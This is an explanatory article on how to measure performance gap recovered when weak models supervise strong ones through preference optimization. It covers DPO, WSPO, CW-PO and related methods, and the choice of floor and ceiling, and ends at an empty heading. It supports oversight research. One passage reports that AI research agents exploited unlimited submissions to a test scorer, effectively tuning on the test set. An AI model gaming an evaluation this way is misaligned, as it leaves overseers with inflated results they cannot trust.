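# Measuring recovered performance when weak models train strong models to write by preference optimization

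## What recovered performance means for generated text

Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how much a strong AI model can learn from a weaker one. It is used in research on weak-to-strong generalization, where researchers train a large language model on labels from a smaller, less capable model and test how far the large model surpasses the small one. The usual motive is oversight, since people may have to train AI systems whose work they cannot reliably check, and having a small model supervise a large one is an easy way to simulate that situation. PGR is 0 if the large model ends up no better than the small one, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with trustworthy labels.

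Researchers designed the measure of recovered performance for tasks with right answers, and have since used weak models to train strong ones to write. The share of the gap that training recovers is harder to measure for writing, mostly because somebody first has to decide what counts as good writing.

### Three models and a ratio

Researchers start by fine-tuning a small pretrained model on trusted labels, meaning labels from people or from an answer key. They let this model, the weak supervisor, label a fresh set of examples, mistakes and all. They then fine-tune a large model on those second-hand labels and nothing else, which gives them the student. Finally they take another copy of the same large model and fine-tune it on trusted labels. All three models go through the same test. The supervisor's score is the weak floor, the score of the large model with trusted labels is the strong ceiling,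 and

PGR = (student score − weak floor) / (strong ceiling − weak floor)

If the floor is 60, the student scores 70 and the ceiling is 80, then PGR is 10/20, or 0.5, which means the student closed half the gap.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to supervise a model with 14 billion parameters. On science questions, the floor was 64.7% accuracy, the ceiling was 93.4% and the plainly fine-tuned student scored 77.9%, for a PGR of 46%. On a set of yes/no reading questions, the floor was 64.9% and the ceiling was 89.9%. A student whose training also rewarded confident predictions scored 62.2% on these questions, for a PGR of about −11%, which is negative because the student scored below its supervisor.

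A PGR of 0 is also slightly odd. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment on open models, pointed out that a student gets this score if it imitates its supervisor perfectly, errors included. To score higher, the student has to be a bit bad at the task it is trained on, because any gain comes from cases where it departs from the weak labels and is right.

Values above 1 mean that the student outscored the strong model trained on trusted labels. This is sometimes a real result, because that "ceiling" is a trained model too and may not be the best one available. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, a 2025 paper on interactive tasks, a student trained on a weak model's attempts at simulated science exercises outscored a ceiling model trained on expert attempts.

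At other times the value is an artefact of dividing by a very small gap. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a PGR of 1537.5%, from a floor of 87.97% accuracy, a ceiling of 88.05% and a student at 89.20%. The student gained 1.23 points, but the gap was only 0.08 points, or about one comparison in a test set of 1,222. On another dataset, with the same two base models, a different training method had a PGR of −1315% because the student lost 3.42 points and the gap was 0.26. Le and colleagues warn about this and print the raw gains next to the ratio, as everyone should. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) has a milder case, where a student's loss of 1.9 points became a PGR of −43% because the gap was only 4.4 points. When there is no gap, there is nothing to recover, and EleutherAI dropped four of its 25 datasets because all three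 models were nearly perfect on them.

### Where the measure came from

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced PGR in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The tasks were 22 standard language datasets, all converted to two-way classification; chess puzzles; and reward modelling, which here meant predicting which of several ChatGPT responses a human had preferred.

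On the language datasets, even very weak supervisors gave a PGR above 20%, and for the largest students it was often above 50%. Adding a training term that reinforced the student's own confident predictions raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when the gap between supervisor and student was widest. In chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% with supervisors near the student's size.

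In reward modelling, Burns and colleagues usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size. They gained another 10 to 20 percentage points by first training the student on the text of the conversations, without the human rankings. To reach 30–40%, they also had to stop training when accuracy on the true labels peaked. This is cheating, as they acknowledge, because an overseer who had the true labels would not need the weak ones.

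Those figures are out of date, and 10% is no longer the state of the art. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study Anthropic published in April 2026, two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat-preference dataset and reached a best PGR of 0.23. Wen, Qiu and colleagues then gave the problem to nine AI agents, which reached 0.97 in five days. The agents could submit predictions to the test scorer as often as they liked, so the test set was effectively a tuning set, and some of the agents exploited that. Results on other tasks are better evidence. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which the agents had used to develop it. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the top ideas on a much larger production model, the gain was half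 a point, which is within the noise.

For a study of writing, the more important fact is that all these numbers are accuracies on fixed labels. Even the chess task, which Burns and colleagues count as generative because the model has to produce a move, has one best move per puzzle. In reward modelling, they treated the reward model's accuracy as the goal and skipped the next step, in which a developer uses that model to train another one to write. They left "complicated generative tasks" to future work. The conference version by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) adds that it would be interesting to study directly how well weak reward models can align the models that write. The agents' 0.97 is also for two-way classification, and in May 2026 Le and colleagues still listed preference training of a writing model and open-ended generation as future work.

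A recovery of 10% in reward modelling concerns picking the better of two existing texts, and does not predict how well a student would write. A somewhat inaccurate reward model might train nearly as good a writer as an accurate one if its mistakes fall on pairs where the choice hardly matters. Or the writer might learn to exploit the mistakes and write much worse than the reward model's accuracy suggests.

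### The vocabulary of preference training

Developers usually teach a pretrained language model to be a useful assistant in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it to reproduce example responses one token at a time. SFT is good at teaching the format of an answer. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the preference stage that follows as working on whole responses, with a training signal that marks which response is better and therefore also which kinds to avoid. Lambert warns that this stage relies on noisier data and on proxies for the true goal, and anyone who measures its results has the same two problems.

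The training data consists of preference pairs, each with one prompt and two responses, one of them marked as better. The mark is only relative. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) points out that both responses may be flawed, and that a single mark does not show which qualities led to the choice.

A reward model turns such pairs into a number. Given a prompt and a response, it outputs a score meant to predict what people would prefer. The link between scores and preferences is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

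probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a chance of about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. The log-odds of winning, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), equal the difference between the two scores. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes training a reward model as adjusting its scores until the responses that people chose are likely to win. In the weak-to-strong version, the supervisor supplies the probabilities. If it gives A a 70% chance of winning, the student learns to match that 70% instead of a human's choice.

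This formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a reward of 3.2 means nothing by itself. PGR also uses only differences, so any constant added to the scores cancels out.

A developer can use the reward model to train a writing model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for high-scoring responses, or can train on the pairs without a reward model, as direct preference optimization (DPO) does. Both methods produce a model that generates text, which someone then has to grade.

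Human grading is slow and expensive, so most researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that they ask to grade a response or to choose between two. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) describes the simple version, in which researchers give the judge a prompt and two responses and ask which it prefers, as they would ask a human annotator. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picks its response over that of a fixed opponent, so a model picked on 480 of 800 prompts has a win rate of 60%. The win rate depends on the opponent and the judge as well as the model, and the same model would win more often against a weaker opponent.

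### What changes when the output is free text

In a classification task, the researcher counts how often the model's answer matches the answer key, but free text has no key. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other explains in 53 words that it depends on personal taste. Neither is incorrect, and no list of acceptable answers could cover everything else a sensible adviser might write.

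A judge then has to score the text, so PGR depends on the judge as well as the models. Suppose one judge scores the floor, student and ceiling at 60, 70 and 80. A second judge gives long answers higher scores, and the student's answers are long, so this judge scores the three models at 60, 78 and 80. PGR rises from 0.5 to 0.9 although the student has not changed. The bias changes PGR because it raises only the student's score. Adding the same amount to all three scores would have left PGR at 0.5.

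The trusted labels are also a problem, because the scheme assumes that there is a correct set of preferences for the ceiling model to learn from. Zhang and colleagues examined the individual votes behind two human-labelled datasets and looked for pairs on which annotators disagreed about the winner, leaving out cases where everyone was close to indifferent. They found such disagreement in about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Most of these disagreements did not come from carelessness. In a sample they classified by hand, response length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%.

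This disagreement matters only so much, because annotators had strong opposing preferences in only 11% and 15% of all pairs. A recovered fraction is also an average over many prompts, and people who disagree about a particular prompt may still agree on which of two models writes better overall. But a PGR of 1 does mean something different for free text. On a science quiz, it means that the student scores as well as a model trained on the right answers, while for free text it means that the judge rates the student as highly as a model trained, typically, on the majority's preferences. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that the way researchers combine annotators' votes determines which interpretations of a prompt the model can learn from. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions whether annotators had a preference at all before being asked for one.

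The usual measurement tools also hide the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored contested pairs about as decisively as agreed ones, and that LLM judges still picked a winner when people were split. Data filtering can remove disagreement even earlier. The original public release of HelpSteer2, one of the two sources of training labels in the study that reached 0.97, left out examples with high disagreement. The study's trusted labels are probably more reliable than most, which is good for the experiment but makes it an easier test than open-ended writing would be.

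Anyone reporting a recovered fraction for a writing model therefore has six things to decide, preferably in this order and before seeing the results. The first is the floor, the score that counts as zero recovery, which could be the weak supervisor's own or the strong model's before any weak supervision. The second is the ceiling, which depends on whose labels count as the best available and on how to train the model that gets them. The third is the score, which might be a grade, a reward or a win rate against a fixed opponent. The fourth is the scale, because the same win rate can give different fractions as a percentage and as log-odds. The fifth is the judge, a choice that includes checking whether it favours one of the three models. The last is the error bars, which have to cover the whole ratio, because when the floor and ceiling differ by only one comparison in 1,222, a gain of about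 one point can become a recovered fraction of 1537.5%.

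## How weak models supervise text generation

The right floor and ceiling depend on what the weak model contributes to training. In classification, it labels examples. In text generation, it might label pairs of responses, write responses itself, or supply the change in its own probabilities as a training target. Most of these methods use direct preference optimization (DPO) or its mathematics. Researchers evaluate them with different floors, ceilings and scores, so it helps to know what each method does before comparing results.

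### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from reinforcement learning with a reward model, in which a developer trains the writer to maximize

average reward − β × (divergence from the reference model)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the writer from before preference training, usually the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the writer's probabilities have moved from that copy, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Developers include this penalty because a reward model is only reliable on text similar to its training data, and because without the penalty the writer may produce only a few high-scoring answers.

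This problem has an exact solution. If r(y) is the reward of response y, the best possible writer gives y the probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Nobody can compute Z in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. But the formula can also run backwards, from the writer to the reward:

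r(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z cancels. What remains is the DPO loss for one preference pair:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

π(chosen) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole chosen response, computed token by token, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the Bradley-Terry formula. The implicit reward of a response is β log(π/π_ref), which is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if less likely. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form can express any reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model, up to a constant for each prompt.

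Suppose β is 0.5. At the start of training the model is identical to its reference, so both implicit rewards are 0, the predicted chance that the chosen response is preferred is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that later in training the chosen response is 20 times as likely as under the reference, and the rejected one is half as likely. The implicit rewards are then about 1.50 and −0.35, the predicted chance is 86%, and the loss is 0.15. If β were 0.1, the gap between the two log-ratios would have to be five times as large to reach the same loss, which is why a small β lets the model drift further from its reference.

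Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. In the example, the weight on the pair is 0.5 at the start and 0.14 later.

DPO suits weak supervisors because they only have to identify the better of two responses. A model can learn from a pair of mediocre responses if the better one is labeled as preferred. A DPO-trained model can also serve as a reward model without separate training. Anyone who has both the model and its reference model can compute the implicit reward of any text, including text that the trained model could not have written.

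### Weak labels on existing pairs

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, use the weak model as a labeller. Their main dataset is HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations in which crowd workers marked the more helpful or harmless of two responses. They keep the human labels on one part of the data and hide them on the rest. The procedure then has three stages:

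1. They train the weak model, which can be as small as 125 million parameters, on the labelled part. It first learns to imitate the human-chosen responses through SFT and then goes through DPO on the labelled pairs.
2. For every unlabelled pair, they compute the weak model's implicit reward for both responses, β log(π_weak/π_weak,SFT), and mark the response with the higher reward as chosen.
3. They train the strong model on these weak labels, again with SFT on the chosen responses followed by DPO on the pairs. The strong model's own SFT version is the reference in the DPO loss.

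The student trains on text from an existing dataset, and the weak model supplies only one bit per pair, indicating which text is preferred. The ceiling is the same strong model trained in the same way on the same pairs, but with human labels instead of the weak model's. Tao and Li train this model for comparison.

The floor is harder to choose. A weak model with 125 million parameters may label tolerably but write very badly, so a student with 13 billion parameters could write better with hardly any help from the labels. A more natural floor is the strong model before any weak supervision, which means before stage 3, because the SFT in that stage already uses the weak labels. If the floor were the strong model after SFT, the measure would capture only what DPO adds.

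Tao and Li's labels also leave out the weak model's confidence, so a pair of responses that it scores almost equally counts as much as a pair with an obvious winner. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) weights each pair by that confidence, a method it calls confidence-weighted preference optimization (CW-PO).

They also simplify the labeller. They replace the weak model's output layer with one that produces a single number, s, and train it on the human-labelled pairs with the ordinary reward-model loss, −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)). Their argument is that DPO holds the weak model close to its reference, which is pointless for a model that only has to compare responses. In most experiments they use 30% of the pairs for this step. The weak model then labels the remaining 70%, and each pair gets the weight

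w = 2(σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)) − 0.5)

The student minimizes w times the DPO loss, averaged over pairs. The same weight works with other preference losses. A score difference of 0 gives a weight of 0, so the pair has no effect. A difference of 1 gives 0.46 and 3 gives 0.91. If the weak model is right with probability p = σ(score difference), then w is 2p − 1, the chance that the label is right minus the chance that it is wrong. This interpretation requires the weak model's confidence to be accurate. A label that is confidently wrong gets nearly full weight.

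In CW-PO the weak model has no writing score, because it outputs a number instead of text. Using the supervisor's own score as the floor would require training a second copy of the small model to write. Afzali and colleagues instead score each student against the strong model's SFT version. They also train the strong model directly on the human-labelled pairs, which is a sensible practical floor because a developer with no weak labeller would do the same.

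The ceiling is the strong model trained with ordinary DPO on human labels for the same 70% of pairs. It differs from the student in both the source of the labels and the absence of confidence weights, so a student that beats it might do so because of the weak model's labels or because of the weighting.

### The weak model's change in log-probability

Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, skip the labels and hand the student the implicit reward itself. Their method, WSPO, needs the weak model in two versions, before and after preference training. The log of the ratio between the two versions' probabilities shows how much that training raised or lowered the probability of a given response. They then train the strong model to make a matching change:

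loss = (1/length) × ( γ log[π_strong(y)/π_strong,ref(y)] − log[π_weak(y)/π_weak,ref(y)] )²

This is a squared error between two log-ratios, divided by the length of the response. It reaches zero when the strong model's log-ratio equals the weak model's log-ratio divided by γ.

If γ is 1, the strong model copies the size of the weak model's change. Below 1 it exaggerates the change, and above 1 it changes less. For example, if preference training made a response 1.2 times as likely under the weak model, the target for the strong model is also 1.2 times when γ is 1, 1.44 times when γ is 0.5, and about 6.2 times when γ is 0.1, the value Zhu and colleagues use in their main experiments. At that value, a response that became 0.8 times as likely gets a target of about 0.11 times.

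In the derivation, γ is the strong model's penalty for moving away from its reference model divided by the weak model's, so a small γ lets the strong model move further. A WSPO student can therefore outperform its supervisor partly by making a larger version of the change its supervisor learned.

WSPO's derivation relies on an approximation that may not hold. The exact solution includes a constant like the Z in DPO, but WSPO doesn't use pairs, so the constant doesn't cancel. Zhu and colleagues argue that it will be close to 1 because the strong model's probabilities must sum to 1. This is exactly true if γ is 1 and the two reference models are identical. But when γ is 0.1, the weak model's ratios are raised to the tenth power and there is no reason for the constant to stay near 1, so the loss may have a target that no real model can match. The method could still work well as an approximation.

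WSPO's training data are prompts with one response each. The method uses the response only to compare the two models' changes, so nobody has to judge whether it is good. Zhu and colleagues mostly use the chosen responses from a preference dataset, but they also run the method on the rejected ones. They use weak and strong models from the same family, such as the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2, and do not test transfer between different architectures.

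The experiments by Zhu and colleagues already provide nearly everything needed to set a floor and a ceiling. The weak model can write, so the usual floor, the weak model after preference training, is available. The strong model before WSPO is an alternative floor. The ceiling is the strong model after ordinary DPO on the data used to align the weak model, and Zhu and colleagues train this model too. But in some of their experiments, the strong model is a chat model that its developer had already trained heavily on preferences. More DPO on a public dataset may not improve such a model, and then there is no gap to recover.

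Two methods from 2026 also start from a weak model's before-and-after ratio. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio as a reward on every token the student generates, with a penalty for moving away from the student's starting point. The ideal solution has the same form as WSPO's, but the student learns from its own text instead of a fixed dataset. The paper applies the method to mathematical reasoning, where the weak model's change comes from reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The natural floor is the strong model before training, and the natural ceiling is the strong model trained directly with the same reinforcement learning.

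Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, use the weak model only to supply a direction for the student's updates. The student learns by reinforcement learning from an automatic checker, and they enlarge the part of each update that lies along the weak model's change, whether it points the same way or the opposite way. Because the checker determines which outputs are better, the method is limited to tasks that can be checked automatically, such as mathematics, logic and code. In a measure of recovered performance, the weak model can serve as the floor, but the obvious ceiling is the strong model trained with the checker alone. The fraction of that gap recovered would reflect how fast the student learned more than the quality of the weak supervision.

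### Text from weak writers

The weak model can also write the training text. The simplest version is SFT on its responses, which teaches the student the weak model's faults as well as its strengths. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) describes ConG, a method meant to get better text from the same weak model.

ConG again uses the weak model before and after preference training, here called the unaligned and aligned versions. At each step of writing, it gives every candidate for the next token the score

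(1 − α) log[π_aligned(token)/π_unaligned(token)] + α log π_aligned(token)

and samples from the probabilities that these scores imply. With α at 1, this is ordinary sampling from the aligned model. As α falls, the method increasingly favours tokens that preference training made more likely. Researchers call this contrastive decoding. The first term is the weak model's implicit reward for a single token, apart from scale, so the method amounts to writing text that the weak model's own reward would rate highly.

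Suppose the aligned model gives one word a probability of 0.4 and another 0.3, while the unaligned model gives them 0.4 and 0.1. Ordinary sampling from the aligned model favours the first word. With α at 0.5, ConG favours the second, by about 60 to 40 if these are the only two candidates, because preference training tripled its probability. Using the ratio alone could favour nonsense tokens, since a token whose probability rose from one in a million to one in ten thousand has a ratio of 100. ConG therefore drops any token whose probability under the aligned model is below a set fraction of the top token's.

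The strong model first goes through SFT on the contrastively decoded text. It then writes its own response to each prompt, and DPO treats the weak model's text as chosen and the strong model's as rejected, without a judge comparing them. The rationale is that contrastive decoding approximately maximizes the weak model's implicit reward, so the weak model's text should score higher on that reward on average. If the strong model already writes better than the weak model in ways that this reward misses, DPO will push it away from its own better answers.

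Because the weak model now writes text, its own score is a natural floor. That score can be measured with ordinary sampling or contrastive decoding, and the aligned weak model may write differently with each. The student trains on the contrastive text. If that text is better than the weak model's ordinary output, a student that only copies it will score above the ordinary-sampling floor and appear to have recovered performance, so the contrastive score is the stricter floor. The natural ceiling is the strong model's score after the same preference training that the weak model received. The paper compares ConG only with other weak-to-strong methods and the untrained strong model, so calculating a recovered fraction would require an extra training run.

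Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *MACPO*, have the weak and strong models generate training data for each other. They first train the weak teachers on good answers to half of the questions, and train the student on the teachers' answers to the other half. For each question in this second half, the student's chosen response comes from a weak teacher and its rejected response comes from a copy of the student deliberately trained to behave badly. The teachers' chosen responses come from the student, and their rejected responses come from their own badly behaved copies. They then train both the student and the teachers with DPO, and repeat the process for up to three rounds. If there are several teachers, the student learns from the answer to which it assigns the lowest perplexity.

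Lyu and colleagues add an SFT term on the chosen response to the DPO loss because DPO depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so the loss can fall while both responses become less likely. The weak teachers improve during training, which complicates measurement. The floor has to be a teacher from before the exchange, or it will rise as the student learns. The ceiling would be the strong model trained on good answers to the questions for which the student got only weak answers.

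Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, use no labeller. They pair a response from a 3-billion-parameter model with one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, always mark the larger model's response as chosen, and train an 8-billion-parameter student on the pairs with DPO. They hypothesize that the student can learn to write better from the difference between the two responses, even if both are worse than what it can already write. Some labels are wrong because the smaller model will sometimes write the better response.

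The student's starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, is a better floor here than the weak writer. Geng and colleagues chose writers that were no better than the starting model, so a student that learned nothing could still show positive recovery if a weaker writer set the floor. The ceiling can be the model that the developers of Tülu 3 trained from the same starting model, using DPO on responses from much larger models, with GPT-4o judging which responses were better. Geng and colleagues keep the starting model and the prompts fixed, which makes the comparison unusually clean, although the ceiling differs in both the responses and the preference labels.

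### Weak feedback on the student's own text

In the remaining approach, the student writes the text and the weak models evaluate it. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses several weak models to represent people who disagree. Its generation task is slot filling, which means extracting details such as a restaurant's name from a spoken request.

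The student first goes through SFT on outputs that the weak models wrote. Cui and colleagues also pass on the weak models' confidence in each word. Because weak and strong models may split words into different tokens, they multiply the weak model's token probabilities to get a probability for each whole word, then divide that up among the strong model's tokens. Their method is "Bayesian" because the student learns a distribution over the labels that weak models might give. With only a few weak models, their average could be a poor guide to the full range of those labels.

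The preference stage comes next. For each input, the student generates several outputs. Every weak model scores each output by how probable it finds that text, and a weighted sum combines the scores. The output with the highest total becomes the chosen response and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected response. Since the weak models make mistakes, Cui and colleagues use a cautious version of the loss called conservative DPO:

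loss = (1 − ε) × DPO loss(chosen, rejected) + ε × DPO loss(rejected, chosen)

The constant ε is the assumed chance that a label is reversed. In ordinary DPO, the loss keeps falling as the implicit-reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses widens. With ε at 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model gives the chosen response a 90% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.2, and it rises if the gap widens further.

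Raw probability is a reasonable score for slot filling, where the right output is short and the weak models have learned what it looks like. It would be a worse score for essays because it tends to favour common phrasing. Tao and Li's implicit reward partly avoids this by dividing the raw probability by the reference model's probability, so a response does not score highly just because its phrasing is common.

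The weak models write training text for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and label preference data for direct preference optimization (DPO). Cui and colleagues measure recovered performance against the usual ceiling, the strong model trained on the true answers. The floor could be the best weak model, the average weak model or the whole group acting together. The group is the fairest floor, because a student that only matches the group's combined judgement has not gone beyond its supervision, even if it beats every member.

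In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) have the weak model critique the student's answers instead of scoring them, and the student then revises. They keep the critiques that are relevant and lead to a correct revision, then train the student to predict, without seeing the critique, the tokens it would favour if it had seen the critique. This is distillation and involves no preference pairs. The student before training is the natural floor, since the weak critic never has to answer the question itself, and the strong model trained on correct answers is the ceiling. But filtering the critiques also requires knowing which revisions are correct, so some of the supervision comes from an answer key, and a recovered fraction would include the answer key's contribution as well as the weak critic's.

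## Choosing the weak floor and the strong ceiling

In the tasks that Burns and colleagues studied, the weak supervisor's accuracy was a sensible zero point for PGR because the student started as a pretrained model that had not been trained on the task. A student trained to write often starts as a finished chat model, which may already write far better than its supervisor. If it does, using the supervisor's score as the floor gives the student a high PGR before it has learned anything from the supervisor. The ceiling can also fail if further preference training does not improve the chat model.

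### Four floors and three ceilings

The usual floor is the score of the weak model's own text, which exists only if the weak model can write. The strong model before fine-tuning is a better floor when it already writes better than the weak model, and it requires no extra training. A researcher can also use the strong model after SFT only, which excludes from the measured gain whatever the model gets from imitating the format and style of the training responses. The strictest floor is the strong model trained in the same way on the same pairs, but with a coin flip deciding which response in each pair is labeled better. Any gain this model makes comes from the text and the training process, since the labels contain no information.

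The strong model trained on human labels is the ceiling closest to the original definition. Labels from a stronger AI are a cheaper alternative, and many public preference datasets contain only AI labels. A third choice is the model trained with the best known recipe, which is the highest-scoring model anyone has trained from the same pretrained model, with any data and method. This ceiling is the hardest to beat, but it rises whenever somebody finds a better recipe, so recovered fractions from different years may not be comparable.

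Each combination of floor and ceiling answers a different question:

| Floor | Ceiling: human labels | Ceiling: a stronger AI's labels | Ceiling: best known recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model's own text | How far does the student get from its supervisor's level to that of a human-supervised model? | How far does it get towards the level of a model supervised by a stronger AI? | How far does it get towards the best version of itself? |
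| Starting model | What share of the benefit of human labels do weak labels provide? | What share of the benefit of a stronger AI labeller do they provide? | How much of the known room for improvement does weak supervision use? |
| Strong model after SFT only | What share of the gain from human preferences, beyond imitation, do weak preferences provide? | What share of the gain from a stronger AI's preferences do they provide? | How much of what is possible beyond imitation do they provide? |
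| Strong model trained on uninformative labels | How much of the useful information in human labels do weak labels contain? | How much of the useful information in a stronger AI's labels do they contain? | How much of the best recipe's lead over label-free training can weak labels supply? |

A developer deciding whether to pay for human labels needs the starting model as the floor and the human-labelled model as the ceiling. For someone studying oversight, who wants to know what the weak supervisor contributed, a model trained on uninformative labels is the best floor. Geng and colleagues' student matched the average score of a model trained with GPT-4o's labels on 11 benchmarks. With that model as the ceiling and the starting model as the floor, their results imply a PGR of about 1.

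Some algebra shows how much the floor matters. Let h be the PGR that the untouched starting model gets when the weak model is the floor:

h = (starting model − weak floor) / (ceiling − weak floor)

Then for any student,

PGR from the weak floor = h + (1 − h) × PGR from the starting model

Suppose the weak model scores 20, the starting model 56 and the ceiling 60, so that the head start h is 0.9. This head start then makes up nearly all of a student's PGR from the weak floor. A student that scores 58 gets a PGR of 0.95, although it has gained only half of what training on good labels would have given it. A student that training has damaged, so that it scores 54, still gets 0.85.

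### WSPO and the ceiling that did not rise

The head start is even larger in the main experiment by Zhu and colleagues. Their method, WSPO, trains a strong model to reproduce and exaggerate the change that preference training made to a weak one. The weak model was Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and the strong one was Qwen2-7B-Instruct, both chat models that their developer had already trained on preferences. Zhu and colleagues trained both further with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 pairs ranked by GPT-4's ratings. The 7B model after DPO serves as a ceiling of the stronger-AI kind. The student is the original 7B model trained with WSPO on the 1.5B model's change.

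They scored all the models on three benchmarks with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts and gives a win rate against an early version of GPT-4. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent, and reports both a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which adjusts statistically for differences in response length. MT-Bench has 80 questions, and the judge grades each answer from 1 to 10. Zhu and colleagues do not report PGR, so the last three rows here are calculated from their scores:

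| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model after DPO | 4.00 | 8.93 | 6.77 | 5.60 |
| Starting model | 39.70 | 30.73 | 28.32 | 7.19 |
| Strong model after DPO (ceiling) | 39.30 | 32.10 | 28.15 | 7.26 |
| WSPO student | 49.60 | 47.04 | 48.32 | 7.33 |
| Student's PGR, weak floor | 1.29 | 1.64 | 1.94 | 1.04 |
| Starting model's PGR, weak floor | 1.01 | 0.94 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
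| Student's PGR, starting model as floor | −24.75 | 11.91 | −117.6 | 2.00 |

On Arena-Hard, the starting model already has a PGR of 1.01 before any training, so the student's PGR of 1.29 doesn't show that weak supervision recovered the whole gap. DPO made the strong model slightly worse, which puts the ceiling 0.40 points below the starting model. If the starting model is used as the floor, the student's gain of 9.90 points is divided by −0.40, and PGR is about −25. That value would suggest that weak supervision badly damaged the model, although the model improved a lot.

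The other columns are not much better. Depending on the benchmark, the student recovered 1.04, 1.29, 1.64 or 1.94 times the gap when measured from the weak floor, and between −118 and 12 times the gap when measured from the starting model. Only the raw gains make sense: 9.9 points on Arena-Hard, 16.3 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 0.14 on MT-Bench, although MT-Bench's 80 questions are too few to be sure of such a small difference.

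Zhu and colleagues tried six values of β, the setting that limits how far DPO moves the model from its reference. Arena-Hard scores ranged from 35.7 to 39.3, all below the starting model's 39.7, so poor tuning seems unlikely to explain the drop. The reported ceiling is the best of the six scores on Arena-Hard itself, which if anything inflates it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback may already have been part of the developer's training data, or that DPO on it may have harmed a model that had been trained with a better process.

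The sweep also shows that a badly tuned ceiling can inflate the student's PGR. With only the smallest β, the ceiling would have been 35.7, and PGR from the weak floor would have risen from 1.29 to 1.44 with no change in the student. In a separate test, the researchers used SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its Arena-Hard score, measured with a different judge, fell from 50.3 to 3.5 with one choice of settings and to 0 with another. The weak model scored 14.6, so the ceiling was below the floor in both cases. This is an extreme example, but reporting only a ratio could easily hide a milder one.

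A repeat with Llama models gives the most usable PGR values in the study, because DPO improved the strong model on two of the three benchmarks. It raised the 8B model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 37.18 to 42.84, and its MT-Bench grade from 6.68 to 6.96. The WSPO student, trained with a 1B weak model, reached 45.62 and 7.11. With the starting model as the floor, PGR is 1.49 on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.54 on MT-Bench. On Arena-Hard, DPO again gave no usable ceiling, because the 8B model went from 48.3 to 48.2, while the student scored 57.2.

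An earlier experiment by Zhu and colleagues, on single-turn dialogue, uses an SFT-only model as the floor and a model trained on human labels as the ceiling. They trained the pretrained 7B model on the human-preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, and then applied either DPO or WSPO. GPT-4o mini compared each model's answers with the human-preferred ones. The win rate was 38.8% after SFT, 57.8% after DPO and 61.8% after WSPO, which gives a PGR of 1.21. A second judge's win rates give 1.20. The gap between floor and ceiling is 19 points, which is large enough to keep the PGR stable, but the student leads the ceiling by only four points and each win rate is uncertain by two or three.

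### Separating the labels from the method

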